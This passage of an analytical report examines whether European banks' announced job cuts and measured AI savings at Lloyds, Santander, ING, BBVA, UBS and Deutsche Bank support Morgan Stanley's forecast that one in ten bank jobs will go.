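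Hubs may make it easier to cut bank jobs. Suppose five banks each close a branch in the same town and share a hub. At 6.6 jobs per branch, they employed 33 people there. If each bank now sends one employee to the hub for one day a week, together they need the equivalent of one full-time employee. The Post Office staff at the counter do not count as bank employees.

On 16 November 2026, HM Treasury promised a stricter law to protect access to in-person banking, on which more than three million British adults regularly rely, in *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026). The independent review behind the decision, the UK government's *Access to Banking Services*, recommended requiring large banks to fill gaps in services such as opening accounts, as well as in access to cash. It gave 2028 as the expected start date for the rules.

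Banks would gain little by closing branches early to avoid the new duty, because the review also calls for them to fill existing gaps. They could probably meet the duty with more hubs, or hubs that offer more services. That would preserve some jobs, since advice on a bereavement or a power of attorney requires trained bank staff on more than one day a week.

The new law would have little effect on Morgan Stanley's forecast. Britain had about one in nine of the branch closures in the EU and UK in 2025. Even if the law stopped British closures completely for five years, it would save about 13,000 jobs, at 6.6 per branch, or 6% of the 212,000 job losses forecast.

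## What the banks' AI systems have saved so far

Branch closures at today's pace would account for only about a sixth of the job losses in Morgan Stanley's first forecast. Most of the rest depends on technology taking over work in central services. Lloyds, Santander, ING and the Spanish bank BBVA have published results from their AI systems. The tools clearly save time, but Lloyds and Santander, which put a money value on the benefits, valued them at only about 0.5% of their costs in 2025 and early 2026.

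Time saved by AI reduces a bank's reported costs only if employees leave, the bank does not replace them, and the software costs less than they did. If a team instead uses the time to serve more customers, the bank avoids hiring but spends as much as before.

### What AI does in four kinds of work

*State of AI* (2026), a study by the consultancy KPMG, found that banks use AI mainly to cut costs. They use it mostly for identity and money laundering checks, customer service and software development.

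Before a bank accepts a company as a customer, it has to find out who owns it, check the owners against sanctions lists and estimate the risk of money laundering. Bankers call this "know your customer" (KYC). Evident, a firm that tracks banks' use of AI, says analysts at ING used to search the documents by hand and often asked several companies in one group for the same document. Generative AI can extract the relevant details and draft a summary of the risks attached to a country or product. FinAi News reports that analysts can then start their analysis straight away and the bank needs to contact the client less often.

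An analyst still has to judge whether a complicated ownership structure has an honest purpose, and EU law requires a senior manager to approve customers such as government ministers. Much of the delay comes from waiting for the client to reply, which takes up little staff time. AI can therefore speed up account opening without saving nearly as much labour.

Once the customer has an account, monitoring software compares each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and raises an alert if it looks odd. An investigator then gathers the payment history, looks up the other party and decides whether there is an innocent explanation, as there is for most alerts. AI can rank the alerts, collect the background and draft the case file. ING uses AI to focus reviews on real risks, according to FF News. Santander (2026) reported in June that AI models at Openbank, its online bank, process about 100,000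 alerts a year and can cut investigations from hours to minutes.

A person normally decides whether to report a customer to the authorities, because a wrong decision can harm an innocent customer or expose the bank to a fine. A bank may also review more alerts if each review costs less. If AI halves the time per alert and the bank examines twice as many, it catches more criminals with the same number of investigators.

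In software development, a programmer describes what a piece of code should do, and the AI system writes it, tests it and corrects errors. People still decide what to build, review the result and approve its release. Santander says that AI developed 40% of its code in June 2026, and that more than 17,000 people were using AI agents for software in May. The 40% figure doesn't measure time saved. If programmers spend a third of their week writing code and AI does 40% of that work, it saves them at most 13% of their hours, minus the time they spend checking its work.

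Banks also have plenty for programmers to do. Matt Weaver of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a conference in December 2025 that banks were using AI to modernise old systems they had considered "too big a job", S&P Global reported. Such projects use up the time that AI saves, at least until the banks finish them.

Customer calls and chats are the easiest of the four to automate. McKinsey's *Banking on innovation* describes the chatbot that the consultancy helped ING build in seven weeks. When a customer asks a question, the system searches ING's information for possible answers and ranks them by helpfulness. If several fit, it lets the customer choose. It runs a series of safety checks before sending anything.

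Employees take over when the chatbot fails. ING's operations chief says in FStech's *All of ING's product fulfilment is likely to be impacted* that the bank turns off automated conversations that leave too many customers dissatisfied, and has no plans to rely on AI alone in its contact centres. The questions that reach employees are also likely to be harder. If AI answers 40 of 100 calls, and those would have taken employees three minutes each while the other 60 take eight, employees handle 40% fewer calls but spend only 20% less time on calls.

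All four uses also create some new work. ING checks for 140 risks when it introduces a generative AI system, according to Computer Weekly. The Dutch benefits agency UWV also found that new systems add work at first.

### Minutes and hours at Lloyds and BBVA

Lloyds has an AI search tool called Athena for employees who deal with customers. The bank said in July 2025 that Athena had cut by 66% the time they spend looking for information to answer a query. The overall saving is smaller because searching is a small part of the job. If an employee spends one minute of a six-minute call searching, Athena shortens the call by 40 seconds, or 11%.

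BBVA bought 3,300 ChatGPT licences in May 2024 and had 11,000 a year later. Employees who used the tool to automate tasks reported saving an average of 2.8 hours a week, according to BBVA's own AI adoption department. American Banker's *How BBVA is using AI to save employees 3 hours a week* reports that they used it for translation, summaries, help with coding and legal analysis of financial information.

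OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025) rounded this up to three hours. A later OpenAI page again gives about three hours for BBVA's 100,000 users, more than 70% of whom use the tool each week. It is surprising that the average held up, because the first people to get licences were probably among the keenest, so the saving should have fallen as the tool reached everyone else.

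A saving of three hours is 7.5% of a 40-hour week. Across 100,000 employees, that equals the working time of 7,500 people, or about 5,300 if only the weekly users save it. Even if BBVA turned every saved hour into job cuts, its workforce would shrink by less than the 10% in Morgan Stanley's first forecast. BBVA would also struggle to do so, because each person saves only 36 minutes a day, and a manager cannot cut a post by combining small savings from a translator, a lawyer and a programmer. BBVA says the time goes to more valuable work.

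The estimate has other weaknesses. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and BBVA did not compare the tool's users with similar employees who didn't have it. OpenAI also has an interest in a high number because BBVA is its customer.

In Peru, an internal BBVA assistant used by more than 3,000 employees cut the average time to handle a query from about 7.5 minutes to one. OpenAI calls this an improvement of roughly 80%, though those times work out to 87%. An employee with five queries a day would save about half an hour a day. The result has a clear baseline, but its effect on staffing depends on the number of queries.

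Even a successful AI tool can have a small effect. Santander's target in Britain is for AI to resolve about 240,000 calls about cards, 40% of the yearly volume. The bank expects this to free 45,000 hours of employees' time, or about 28 full-time jobs at 1,600 working hours a year. It says the employees will use the time for more complex requests.

### ING: fewer people in operations, almost as many in the bank

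ING offers the best evidence on jobs, because it has published staff numbers alongside its AI results.

ING's customer chatbot has an unusually clear baseline. The older chatbot resolved 40% to 45% of enquiries and the new one, which uses generative AI, handles 65% to 75% of basic questions, according to ING. McKinsey reports that ING first tried the new one on 10% of its Dutch chat customers, which allowed a comparison with those who still had the old one. The gain is therefore 20 to 35 percentage points, although "basic questions" may be easier than the enquiries in the older figure.

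In spring 2026, ING chief executive Steven van Rijswijk told investors that AI fully resolved more than 75% of customer chats without human support, according to MarketBeat's *ING Group Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That figure alone overstates the new technology's contribution, because the old chatbot already dealt with more than half as many chats. The figure may also include chats that customers abandoned.

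The workload in ING's contact centres has fallen by 40%, according to Quartr's *ING Groep (INGA) Morgan Stanley European Financials Conference 2026 summary* (2026). AI is only part of the reason. FStech reports that ING had also spent 18 months fixing problems that made customers call.

ING's chief operating officer, Marnix van Stiphout, puts the productivity gain across operations at 25% when the bank adds AI to a process. He stressed that using AI was not just about people leaving, according to Computer Weekly's *ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI*. In Dutch mortgages, where AI agents extract data and prepare documents, the gain so far is 10% to 15%. Both are ING's own figures and are below the 30% that Morgan Stanley's analysts quoted from banks. In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, ING's goal is to automate 80% of the cases that its systems currently pass to employees.

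If each person produces 25% more, the same work needs 20% fewer people. Van Stiphout's departments employ about a third of ING's staff, or some 20,000 people. A 25% productivity gain in all of these departments would let ING do its current work with about 4,000 fewer employees, or 6.7% of its staff.

ING removes more than 1,000 full-time-equivalent jobs from its operations departments each year, about 5% of their staff. But it adds engineers and staff in growing businesses, so its total workforce fell by only 0.6%, or about 360 jobs, in the year to March 2026. Some of the people who left operations may have moved to other jobs at the bank, since ING runs retraining and redeployment programmes.

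Over the same year, the number of customers who use ING as their main bank on their phones grew by almost 7%, and customer balances grew by more than 5%. If staff numbers had grown as fast as balances, ING would now employ about 3,400 more people. Assuming each would cost €108,000 a year, the figure used earlier for Dutch compliance staff, ING avoided about €360 million in annual costs.

That estimate is generous, since a larger mortgage takes no more work than a smaller one. AI is also not responsible for all of it. ING had automated most of its main customer processes before it used generative AI, and 40% of its operations staff work in international hubs, where pay may be lower. The trend also began earlier, and by the 2025 results the number of staff relative to customer balances had improved by more than 7% since 2023, according to StatementDog's *ING Groep NV (ING) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*,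 a transcript of the results call.

ING's costs still rose by 2% over the 12 months. Chief financial officer Ida Lerner said that savings from earlier restructurings had largely offset wage inflation in the first quarter. ING did become more efficient, because its customers, balances and fees grew much faster than its costs.

ING is making a further round of cuts. Eurofound's *ING, Internal restructuring in Netherlands* (2026) lists about 1,250 operational jobs worldwide, including the 950 in the Netherlands mentioned earlier, and links the cuts to a digitalisation and AI programme expected to save around €350 million. Most of the jobs involve money laundering checks and related work, where AI is a plausible cause of the cuts. Even at €108,000 per job, the cuts would account for only €135 million of the savings.

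### How much has reached the accounts

Lloyds said that more than 50 generative AI tools delivered around £50 million of value in 2025, and that it expected more than £100 million of additional value in 2026 (Financial IT, *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI*, 2026). Santander counted €35 million of value from AI in the first quarter of 2026 and expected the total to pass €200 million by the end of the year.

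The banks' total costs give a sense of scale. Lloyds Banking Group's *2026 Q3 Interim Management Statement* (2026) reports underlying income of £16.1 billion in nine months and forecasts a cost-to-income ratio below 50%, which implies yearly costs of no more than about £10.7 billion. The Corner's *Santander* reports that the bank had revenue of €46.3 billion and a cost-to-income ratio of 41.3% in the first nine months of 2025, which implies costs of about €25.5 billion a year.

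| | Value from AI | As a share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyds, 2025 | £50 million | 0.5% |
| Lloyds, 2026 (expected, additional) | Over £100 million | 0.9% |
| Santander, first quarter of 2026 | €35 million | 0.5% |
| Santander, 2026 (expected) | Over €200 million | 0.8% |
| Morgan Stanley's forecast for European banks, over five years | | 4% to 9% |

The comparison makes the banks' savings look larger than they are, because Santander's figure includes extra revenue as well as lower costs. Lloyds' "value" may do the same, while Morgan Stanley's range covers only costs. The banks also calculated these amounts themselves, and they can influence the result somewhat by choosing where to start measuring. Weaver said it was often hard to decide where to start when measuring a return on AI.

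Savings this small barely show up in a bank's accounts. Santander's operating expenses fell by 1%, or about €190 million, in the first nine months of 2025. This drop came before the bank started its current count of AI benefits, and was more than five times the total for the first quarter of that count. At Lloyds, profit before tax rose by 42% in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because income rose and the bank set aside less to compensate customers. Norman (2026), in *Lloyds beats profit expectations after tightening costs*, partly credits cost control for the bank beating forecasts, but cost control covers much more than AI.

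Both banks expect far more. *'It's going to impact work'* (Norman, 2026) reports that Lloyds announced plans in July to cut £2 billion of costs with the help of AI, but was evasive about whether that meant more job cuts. The £2 billion is 40 times the value Lloyds reported for 2025. If it is a yearly saving, it equals almost a fifth of the bank's present costs, but if it is a total over several years, the effect is much smaller. According to PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* (2026), the strategy uses 800 AI models and runs to 2030. Since Lloyds had only about 50 generative AI tools in 2025, the 800 probably include many older statistical models.

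Santander aims to gain more than €1 billion from AI, over half of it through lower costs, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Santander UK owner reveals plans to cut costs by over £430m*. It is unclear whether this is a yearly amount. In June the bank described it as value generated "between 2026 and 2028", which sounds like a three-year total and would average 1.3% of costs a year. In February, Computer Weekly reported it as an annual figure to be reached by 2028, which would equal 3.9% of costs. The annual reading fits better with Santander's plan to improve its cost-to-income ratio by one percentage point through AI, because one point equals about 2% of its costs.

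Few other banks are much further along. In a September 2025 IBM survey of 853 executives, about 26% of those at financial firms in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said AI was already meeting their goals for financial returns and cost savings. The average across all industries was 20%, according to S&P Global. IBM sells AI services, so it had no incentive to understate the results.

### Is AI causing the job cuts?

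Many bank bosses say AI will remove jobs. Bilanz's *Banken bereiten den Boden für massiven Personalabbau vor* (2026), a Bloomberg story in a Swiss business magazine, quotes several. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase said in December 2025 that AI would eliminate jobs, and Jane Fraser of Citigroup said that some would no longer be needed. John Waldron, president of Goldman Sachs, compared employees to a human assembly line ready for automation. In Europe, Bettina Orlopp of Commerzbank and Bill Winters of Standard Chartered went further by linking AI to cuts their own banks had announced.

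By contrast, Jason Napier of UBS thought banks were not yet becoming more efficient, The Irish Times reported around the turn of the year. According to Norman, an unnamed bank executive told journalists over lunch in May 2026, hours after Standard Chartered announced its cuts, that AI was having no material effect on jobs.

EMARKETER's *Will AI cost Europe's banking sector 200,000 jobs?* calls the large cuts at European banks "unrelated to AI". EMARKETER attributes UBS's cuts to its takeover of Credit Suisse and ABN Amro's to a restructuring after its acquisitions. It also cites Deutsche Bank's €2.5 billion savings plan and HSBC's reorganisation.

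This is convincing for UBS and for most of what HSBC has done. It goes too far for ABN Amro, whose chief executive said AI could take over some of the work in support functions. EMARKETER also contrasted Europe with the United States, where it saw AI savings without major headlines about staff cuts. The Wall Street cuts reported in early 2026 have made that contrast outdated.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Dimon and Fraser were talking about the future, and Napier about the present, so all three could be right.

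The newer results mostly support Napier's description of 2025. Lloyds' £50 million is too little to explain a large job cut, since even if all of it came from staff costs, it would cover only about 650 employees at the £77,000 each estimated earlier for Barclays. By autumn 2026 his statement needed qualifying, because ING was serving more customers with slightly fewer people and Barclays said that AI was one reason it needed fewer developers. But the sums Lloyds and Santander expected for 2026 were still around 1% of costs.

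If AI were the main cause of the job cuts, the largest cuts should be in departments and banks that use it heavily. ING's cuts in KYC and operations fit that pattern, but its plan to make about 400 people redundant in wholesale banking from October 2026 does not, since the bank attributes those cuts to a simpler structure, according to Morningstar's *ING Launches Buyback But Flags Job Cuts and Unit Restructuring* (2026). Santander gave all 185,000 employees access to AI in June, yet Hargreaves Lansdown reports that the bank had announced no job cuts linked to AI. UBS is making some of the deepest cuts in Europe because of a merger.

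AI therefore looks like a secondary cause of the cuts up to late 2026, and the main cause only in particular departments. The forecast for 2030 could still be right, because several of the tools were less than two years old and a bank relying on attrition needs time to turn saved hours into fewer jobs.

### Why both sides may get AI's share wrong

Managers have reasons to exaggerate AI's effects. Investors reward a bank that appears to be ahead in technology, and citing AI sounds better than admitting the bank hired too many people or sales were weak. A forecast of savings also helps justify the money already spent on software. But managers sometimes have reasons to play AI down. Winters had to apologise for his remarks, and Hong Kong's banking supervisor asked Standard Chartered whether AI was a pretext. A bank about to negotiate with its unions may prefer to talk about simpler processes.

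Critics have their own incentives. A union that calls AI an excuse for job cuts can argue that the work still exists and that the bank should keep the people who do it. If it accepted that software had replaced them, it would have to argue for retraining or compensation instead. Critics can also miss AI's effect because they look for dismissals. When five people on a payments team retire and AI lets the others handle the work, the bank doesn't advertise the vacancies and records the departures as ordinary attrition.

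In many cases there may be no correct figure for AI's share of the savings, because AI works best after a bank has simplified the process around it. ING says pilots often fail because the process needs too much redesign to give a worthwhile result. Bouke Hoving, an executive in its wholesale bank, told the magazine The Digital Banker that it was crucial to get the basics right first (ING, 2026).

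Suppose that simplifying a process would cut ten jobs by itself, adding AI to the old process would cut five, and doing both would cut 25. Ten of the 25 cuts then depend on both changes. Management could correctly credit AI with 15 cuts, the number added by using it in the simplified process, and a critic could just as correctly credit it with five, the number it would have achieved alone.

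## Do the banks' own figures add up to 10%?

By early December 2026, the banks in the table below had announced about 33,300 job cuts, not all of them necessarily due to AI. That is 16% of the 212,000 job losses in Morgan Stanley's January forecast, or 1.6% of the staff at the 35 banks it covers. But the four banks with the largest published plans are together cutting 9.7% of their staff. The total is low mostly because some large banks have not said how many jobs they will cut.

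### The announced cuts

The table gives a bank's net figure where one exists. A dash means there is no reliable figure or statement. The last two rows come from press reports, which the banks have not confirmed.

| Bank | Jobs | Share of staff | Gross or net | Period | Done so far | Role given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABN Amro | 5,200 | 18.9% | Net of hiring | 2024–2028 | 2,400 by September 2026 | One of several causes |
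| Barclays | 5,000 | 5.4% | Probably net | 2026 | 1,000 by June | Secondary, except for developers |
| Intesa Sanpaolo | 3,500 | 5% of Italian staff | Net | 2024–2027 | – | – |
| Société Générale | 1,800 | 1.5% | Net | 2026–2027 | – | Minor |
| NatWest | 1,400 | At least 2% | Net | January–September 2026 | All | Part of its technology |
| UniCredit, in Italy | 11 | 0.04% of Italian staff | Net | Agreed in late 2025 | – | – |
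| Standard Chartered | 7,800 | 7.8% | Unclear | 2026–2030 | – | Replaces some support work |
| Commerzbank, 2025 plan | 3,900 | 10.6% | Gross, all replaced | 2025–2028 | – | One example of digitalisation |
| Commerzbank, 2026 plan | 3,000 | 8% | Gross, partly replaced | 2026–2030 | – | A large share |
| ING | 1,650 | 2.8% | Gross | From 2026 | – | Linked to 1,250 of the jobs |
| HSBC, press report | 20,000 | 9.6% | Unclear | Three to five years from March 2026 | Not adopted as a target | Large, according to Bloomberg's sources |
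| UBS, press report | 10,000 | 9% | Unclear | By 2027 | Not confirmed | None, the cause is a merger |

NatWest's figure is a fall that has already happened, not a plan. ING's combines 1,250 jobs in operations with about 400 in wholesale banking. The table leaves out UniCredit's proposal to cut 7,000 jobs at Commerzbank, because adding it to Commerzbank's own figure of 6,900 could count the same jobs twice.

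These figures give three totals, depending on how strict the count is. The last one appears with and without UBS.

| What the total includes | Jobs | Share of the 212,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Net cuts only | 16,900 | 8% |
| Net cuts, plus cuts that are gross or unclear | 33,300 | 16% |
| All of these, plus HSBC's reported 20,000 | 53,300 | 25% |
| All of these, plus UBS's reported 10,000 | 63,300 | 30% |

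If Morgan Stanley meant a net reduction, as the phrase "one in 10 jobs" suggests, 16,900 is the fairest comparison. The net total would rise to 27,700, or 13% of the forecast, if Standard Chartered's target is net and Commerzbank hires hardly anyone to offset its second round of job cuts.

It could also be too high. ABN Amro made 1,500 of its cuts before 2026, and up to 350 of NatWest's came from selling a business. Without those, the net total is about 15,100. Some of ABN Amro's remaining cuts will also fall on contractors, whom the 2.12 million may not include. Most of Standard Chartered's jobs are outside Europe. Barclays' cuts are worldwide too, but Cameron reports that its executives expect them to affect its British arm most.

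The table does not cover Spain's CaixaBank or the Nordic bank Nordea, and any cuts they have announced would add to the total. Even if each had a plan as large as ABN Amro's, the announced cuts would rise only from 16% of the forecast to 21%.

Banks have linked even fewer jobs to AI. Commerzbank's second round of cuts, Standard Chartered's target and ING's operations jobs total about 12,000, and none of the three says AI accounts for its whole cut. Including Barclays would add an unknown number of developer jobs to that total.

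### UBS: many jobs gone, no jobs target

UBS has not published a target for its total headcount, but it has cut more jobs in 2026 than any bank in the table has announced for the year. Its workforce fell by 5,584 FTE, or 5.4%, from 103,177 at the end of 2025 to 97,593 at the end of September, according to UBS's *Quarterly reporting* (2026).

The main cause is the takeover of Credit Suisse, which added about 45,000 employees in 2023. The combined workforce peaked at more than 119,000 that June, Swissinfo reports, so UBS has since removed about 21,500 jobs, or 18%. It still employs far more people than it did before the takeover.

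UBS told Swissinfo that it was working towards "cost targets, not headcount numbers". By September 2026 its merger with Credit Suisse had saved $13.2 billion, and UBS expected $13.7 billion by the end of the year. Todd Tuckner, the finance chief, had said in 2025 that half of the remaining savings would come from technology and half from people and capacity. Much of the money therefore comes from switching off Credit Suisse's computer systems, which doesn't necessarily cut jobs.

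The figure of 10,000 further cuts at UBS comes from a December 2025 report in the Swiss newspaper SonntagsBlick. Reuters noted in *UBS may cut further 10,000 jobs by 2027* (The Financial Express, 2025) that the newspaper did not give a source for the number. Investment International attributed it to internal figures. UBS did not confirm it and said it would keep job cuts as low as possible, mainly through attrition, early retirement and internal moves. UBS has given only one number, about 3,000 redundancies in Switzerland from the merger. Counting those would raise the announced cuts in the table from 33,300 to 36,300.

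SonntagsBlick's figure of 10,000 job cuts now looks plausible. UBS shrank by 6,834 FTE in the year to September 2026, which is more than half of the total whether the cuts are counted from autumn 2025 or from the end of that year. FStech's report that UBS planned to employ 85,000 people by the end of 2026 looks wrong, because the bank would have to cut 12,600 jobs in three months, after cutting 1,492 in the previous three.

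UBS also reduced its outside staff from about 18,000 to 12,400 in the year to September 2026, a drop of 31%. Its total workforce, including outside staff, shrank by 10.1% over the year, compared with 6.5% for employees alone. Part of the drop in outside staff came from UBS filling some external roles with its own employees, which raises the employee count without adding work.

AI may have contributed to these cuts, but UBS does not publish figures separating its effect from the merger's. The bank had 608 uses of AI in operation in September 2026, 81% more than a year earlier, and more than 18,000 of its developers were using AI tools. It reported "measurable productivity gains" among them but gave no figure. Chief executive Sergio Ermotti told investors that large AI programmes would make the bank more efficient while the integration continued, according to Banking Dive. The integration should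 be almost complete by the end of 2026. If UBS keeps shrinking by 5% or more a year after that, the merger alone will no longer explain it.

### Deutsche Bank: cutting in one place, hiring in another

Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank, has a savings target but no jobs target. In November 2025 it promised gross savings of about €2 billion and a cost-to-income ratio below 60% by 2028, down from a target of below 65% for 2025 (Deutsche Bank, 2025).

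Deutsche Bank can reach that ratio without cutting its total costs. It expected revenue to grow from about €32 billion to €37 billion, so costs could rise from €20.8 billion to €22.2 billion, the upper limits under its two targets. As at Barclays, the gross savings mainly offset pay rises and new spending.

Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said in a public interview on 17 March that the bank's German retail business was closing branches and reducing its workforce (*Morgan Stanley European Financials Conference*, 2026, transcript). This would cut costs by a "three-digit million" sum over the coming years. He also wanted to lower costs in technology, compliance and financial crime prevention. At the same time, the bank was hiring in wealth management and planned to invest in people for its corporate business.

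A three-digit number of millions means between €100 million and €999 million. At €108,000 per job, the figure used earlier for Dutch compliance staff, that would equal about 900 to 9,000 jobs if all of it came from pay. Sewing gave no number. Giulia Miotto, whose team at Morgan Stanley published the wider forecast ten weeks later, interviewed him. Her main question about AI was about the bank's loans to companies that the technology might disrupt, not its effect on the bank's own staff.

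Deutsche Bank had 89,879 employees at the end of 2025, only 126 more than a year earlier, according to Stock Analysis' *Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft (LON:0H7D)* (2026). Its workforce had grown by 6% in 2023.

Retirements could change that. Deutsche Bank will lose tens of thousands of employees to retirement in the coming years, and Sewing sees AI as key to coping with this, according to wallstreetONLINE's *35 Prozent weniger Mitarbeiter?* (2026). If the 35% in the headline refers to the whole group, about 31,500 people will leave. Replacing five in every eight, as UniCredit did in Italy, would cut the bank's workforce by 13% without any announcement of job cuts, though the retirements may take longer than five years. Sewing sees the problem as a shortage of staff, so AI would do work that the bank could not find enough people to do.

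### ING, Lloyds and the Spanish banks

ING is cutting more jobs than it has announced, but its workforce is shrinking by less than the announced cuts because it is hiring in other departments. At the present pace, its operations departments would lose over 5,000 jobs in five years, or more than 8% of all ING staff. Its total workforce would shrink by only about 1,800, or 3%.

Lloyds has not said how many jobs it will cut under its plan to save £2 billion. The closest figure is the roughly 1,600 people who work in the branches it is closing, many of whom may move to other posts.

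Santander's targets suggest that AI would cut far fewer than 10% of its jobs. The bank expects AI to lower its cost-to-income ratio by one point, which equals about 2% of its costs. Even if the whole saving came from cutting employees on average pay, it would remove 3.3% of the staff, or about 6,100 of 185,000 jobs. Santander plans to lower the ratio by another 8.3 points, which could include further job cuts but could also come from higher revenue.

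BBVA has attached no job cuts to the time its employees save with ChatGPT.

### What the savings targets could mean in jobs

Barclays and ABN Amro have published both a savings target and a number of job cuts, so it is possible to work out roughly how much each expects to save per job cut. The figure is £220,000 (about €260,000) for Barclays and €173,000 for ABN Amro. These sums are much larger than an employee's pay because most savings programmes also cover suppliers, buildings and software. The table uses both figures to estimate job cuts at three banks that have announced savings but no number of job cuts.

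| Bank | Savings target | Jobs at Barclays' rate | Jobs at ABN Amro's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | €4 billion | 15,400 | 23,100 |
| Deutsche Bank | €2 billion | 7,700 | 11,600 |
| Lloyds | £2 billion | 9,100 | 13,600 |
| Total | | 32,200 | 48,300 |

The result for BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank is between 9% and 13% of staff, close to Morgan Stanley's first forecast. Adding the estimated cuts at all three banks to the 33,300 announced cuts gives 65,500 to 81,600 jobs, or 31% to 38% of the 212,000.

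This is an estimate of posts removed, not of the net change in headcount, and Deutsche Bank also plans to hire. The £2 billion at Lloyds may be a total over several years, which would lower the estimate. Still, it suggests that banks without a jobs target are planning cuts on a similar scale to those with one.

### Nearly 10% where banks have given a number

ABN Amro, Commerzbank, Standard Chartered and Barclays together employ about 257,000 people and have announced 24,900 cuts. That is 9.7% of their staff, although the plans differ widely:

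- ABN Amro is cutting 18.9%.
- Commerzbank is cutting 18.8% in its two rounds, before new hiring.
- Standard Chartered is cutting 7.8%.
- Barclays is cutting 5.4%, in a single year.

Leaving out the 3,900 jobs that Commerzbank intends to replace lowers the combined rate to 8.2%.

Applying that rate to the whole sector would be a mistake, because a bank is most likely to publish a number when it has a large cut to present and needs to impress investors. ABN Amro had high costs, and Commerzbank was resisting a takeover. The other banks with figures in the table are cutting far less. With Société Générale, Intesa, NatWest, UniCredit and ING included, the announced cuts equal about 5% of roughly 646,000 staff.

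### Where the missing jobs are

If Morgan Stanley's list includes all the banks discussed so far, the 2.12 million staff at the listed banks can be divided into three groups. The six large banks in the second row are HSBC, Santander, BNP Paribas, BBVA, UBS and Deutsche Bank.

| | Staff | A 10% cut | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that have given a number | 646,000 | 64,600 | 33,300 |
| Six large banks that have not | 859,000 | 85,900 | 0 |
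| All other banks on the list | 615,000 | 61,500 | 0 |
| Total | 2,120,000 | 212,000 | 33,300 |

The shortfall is about 178,700 jobs, and banks that have given no number account for 147,400 (82%) of them. The forecast therefore depends more on what the six large banks do than on whether ABN Amro or Commerzbank meets its target.

The remaining 31,300 jobs are missing because the banks with published figures are not yet cutting 10%. One reason is that many of their plans end before 2030. Barclays' plan covers only 2026, Société Générale and Intesa have plans that end in 2027, and ABN Amro's plan ends in 2028. If ABN Amro, Société Générale, Intesa and NatWest continued at their present pace until the end of 2030, they would cut another 16,400 jobs, bringing the total to 49,700. If Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs every year, the total would be 69,700, or 10.8% of staff at the banks with published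 figures. But Barclays would account for most of these extra cuts, and 2026 is an unusual year there.

HSBC and UBS also shrank, though neither had a target for its total staff. HSBC lost about 2,600 full-time-equivalent staff in the first half of 2026, and UBS lost 5,600 in the first nine months. If these falls are counted in the same way as NatWest's, the net cuts rise from 16,900 to about 25,100, or 12% of the forecast.

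Slower recruitment attracts even less notice. *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (Short, 2026) opens with Andre Bonnick, who spends hours rehearsing in the hope of a job in finance. A bank that hires fewer people like him does not have to consult a works council about dismissals or book restructuring charges. The change appears only in its staff numbers, often months later.

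Acquisitions make a bank's headcount fall by less than the number of jobs it cuts. ABN Amro, for example, is cutting 5,200 jobs, but its workforce will fall by only about 3,400. Anyone who tests the forecast in 2030 by comparing total headcounts will therefore find a smaller fall than the banks' announcements suggest, unless they add the acquired companies' staff to the starting figure.

### Were disclosures "roughly in line" with 10%?

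The Next Web wrote in its report on the May forecast that the earlier 10% projection was "roughly in line" with what listed European banks had disclosed. It gave no calculation and did not clearly attribute the comparison to Morgan Stanley.

This is wrong for the sector as a whole. At the end of May 2026, before the Barclays and NatWest announcements, the cuts in the table came to about 26,000 jobs. That was 12% of the 212,000, or 1.2% of the banks' staff.

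The claim fits individual banks better. At that time, ABN Amro, Commerzbank and Standard Chartered had announced cuts equal to 12.1% of their combined staff. Including HSBC, with 20,000 job cuts, lowers the figure to 10.7%. The Next Web included HSBC but wrongly described the 20,000 cuts as a commitment. It also gave UBS's savings target as $10 billion, when UBS had already saved $11.5 billion by the end of March. Its examples were a few banks making unusually large cuts, so they could not show what the rest were doing.

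Actual staff numbers are a fairer test, because they do not depend on which banks choose to announce cuts. The January forecast implies that staff numbers will fall by about 2% a year.

| Bank | Period | Change in staff | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Year to September 2026 | −6,834 | −6.5% |
| HSBC | Year to June 2026 | −4,969 | −2.4% |
| ING | Year to March 2026 | About −360 | −0.6% |
| Deutsche Bank | 2025 | +126 | +0.1% |
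| All four | | −12,000 | −2.6% |
| Without UBS | | −5,200 | −1.4% |

The four banks together are shrinking faster than the forecast requires, but the three other than UBS are shrinking more slowly. Ticinonews' *Il personale di UBS continua a calare* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, links UBS's falling staff numbers to the Credit Suisse integration and cost cuts, and does not mention AI. Part of HSBC's fall comes from selling businesses, so the underlying rate of decline at the other three is probably below 1.4%. French banks cut their staff by 0.7% in 2025, and the EU total fell by 0.8%.

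On this evidence, banks other than UBS were shrinking at a third to two thirds of the forecast pace. Four banks are a small sample, and all four periods include months before the forecast. The cuts at Barclays and NatWest suggest the pace rose in the second half of 2026, at least in Britain.

### What the other banks would have to cut

If the banks that have given a number make only their planned cuts, the other banks on the list, with about 1.47 million staff, would have to make the rest for Morgan Stanley's forecast to be right.

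| | For a 10% cut | For a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost at all 35 banks | 212,000 | 424,000 |
| Already announced | 33,300 | 33,300 |
| Left for the other banks | 178,700 | 390,700 |
| As a share of their staff | 12.1% | 26.5% |
| The same, if plans that end early continue to 2030 | 9.7% | 24.0% |

The last row uses a high estimate for Barclays, of 5,000 job cuts a year until 2030. Even at that rate, the other banks would need to cut almost 10% of their staff for the sector to reach 10%.

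If HSBC cut 20,000 jobs under its reported plan and UBS cut 10,000, each would lose slightly less than 10% of its staff. The remaining banks would then have to cut 12.8% of theirs, more than before, because two of the largest employers would have cut less than their share.

Banks also have less time than when Morgan Stanley published its forecast, with four years from December 2026 to reach the 10% cut. The banks without a published number would need to lose about 3% of their present staff a year, minus any cuts they had already made without announcing them. With turnover of 5%, the rate at Société Générale in France, they would have to leave three in five vacancies unfilled. Société Générale plans to leave 45% unfilled, so this would be a faster reduction, but banks could manage it without mass dismissals.

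A 20% cut by mid-2031 would require these banks to lose about 5.9% of their current staff a year. At 5% annual turnover, a bank would miss that target even if it hired nobody.
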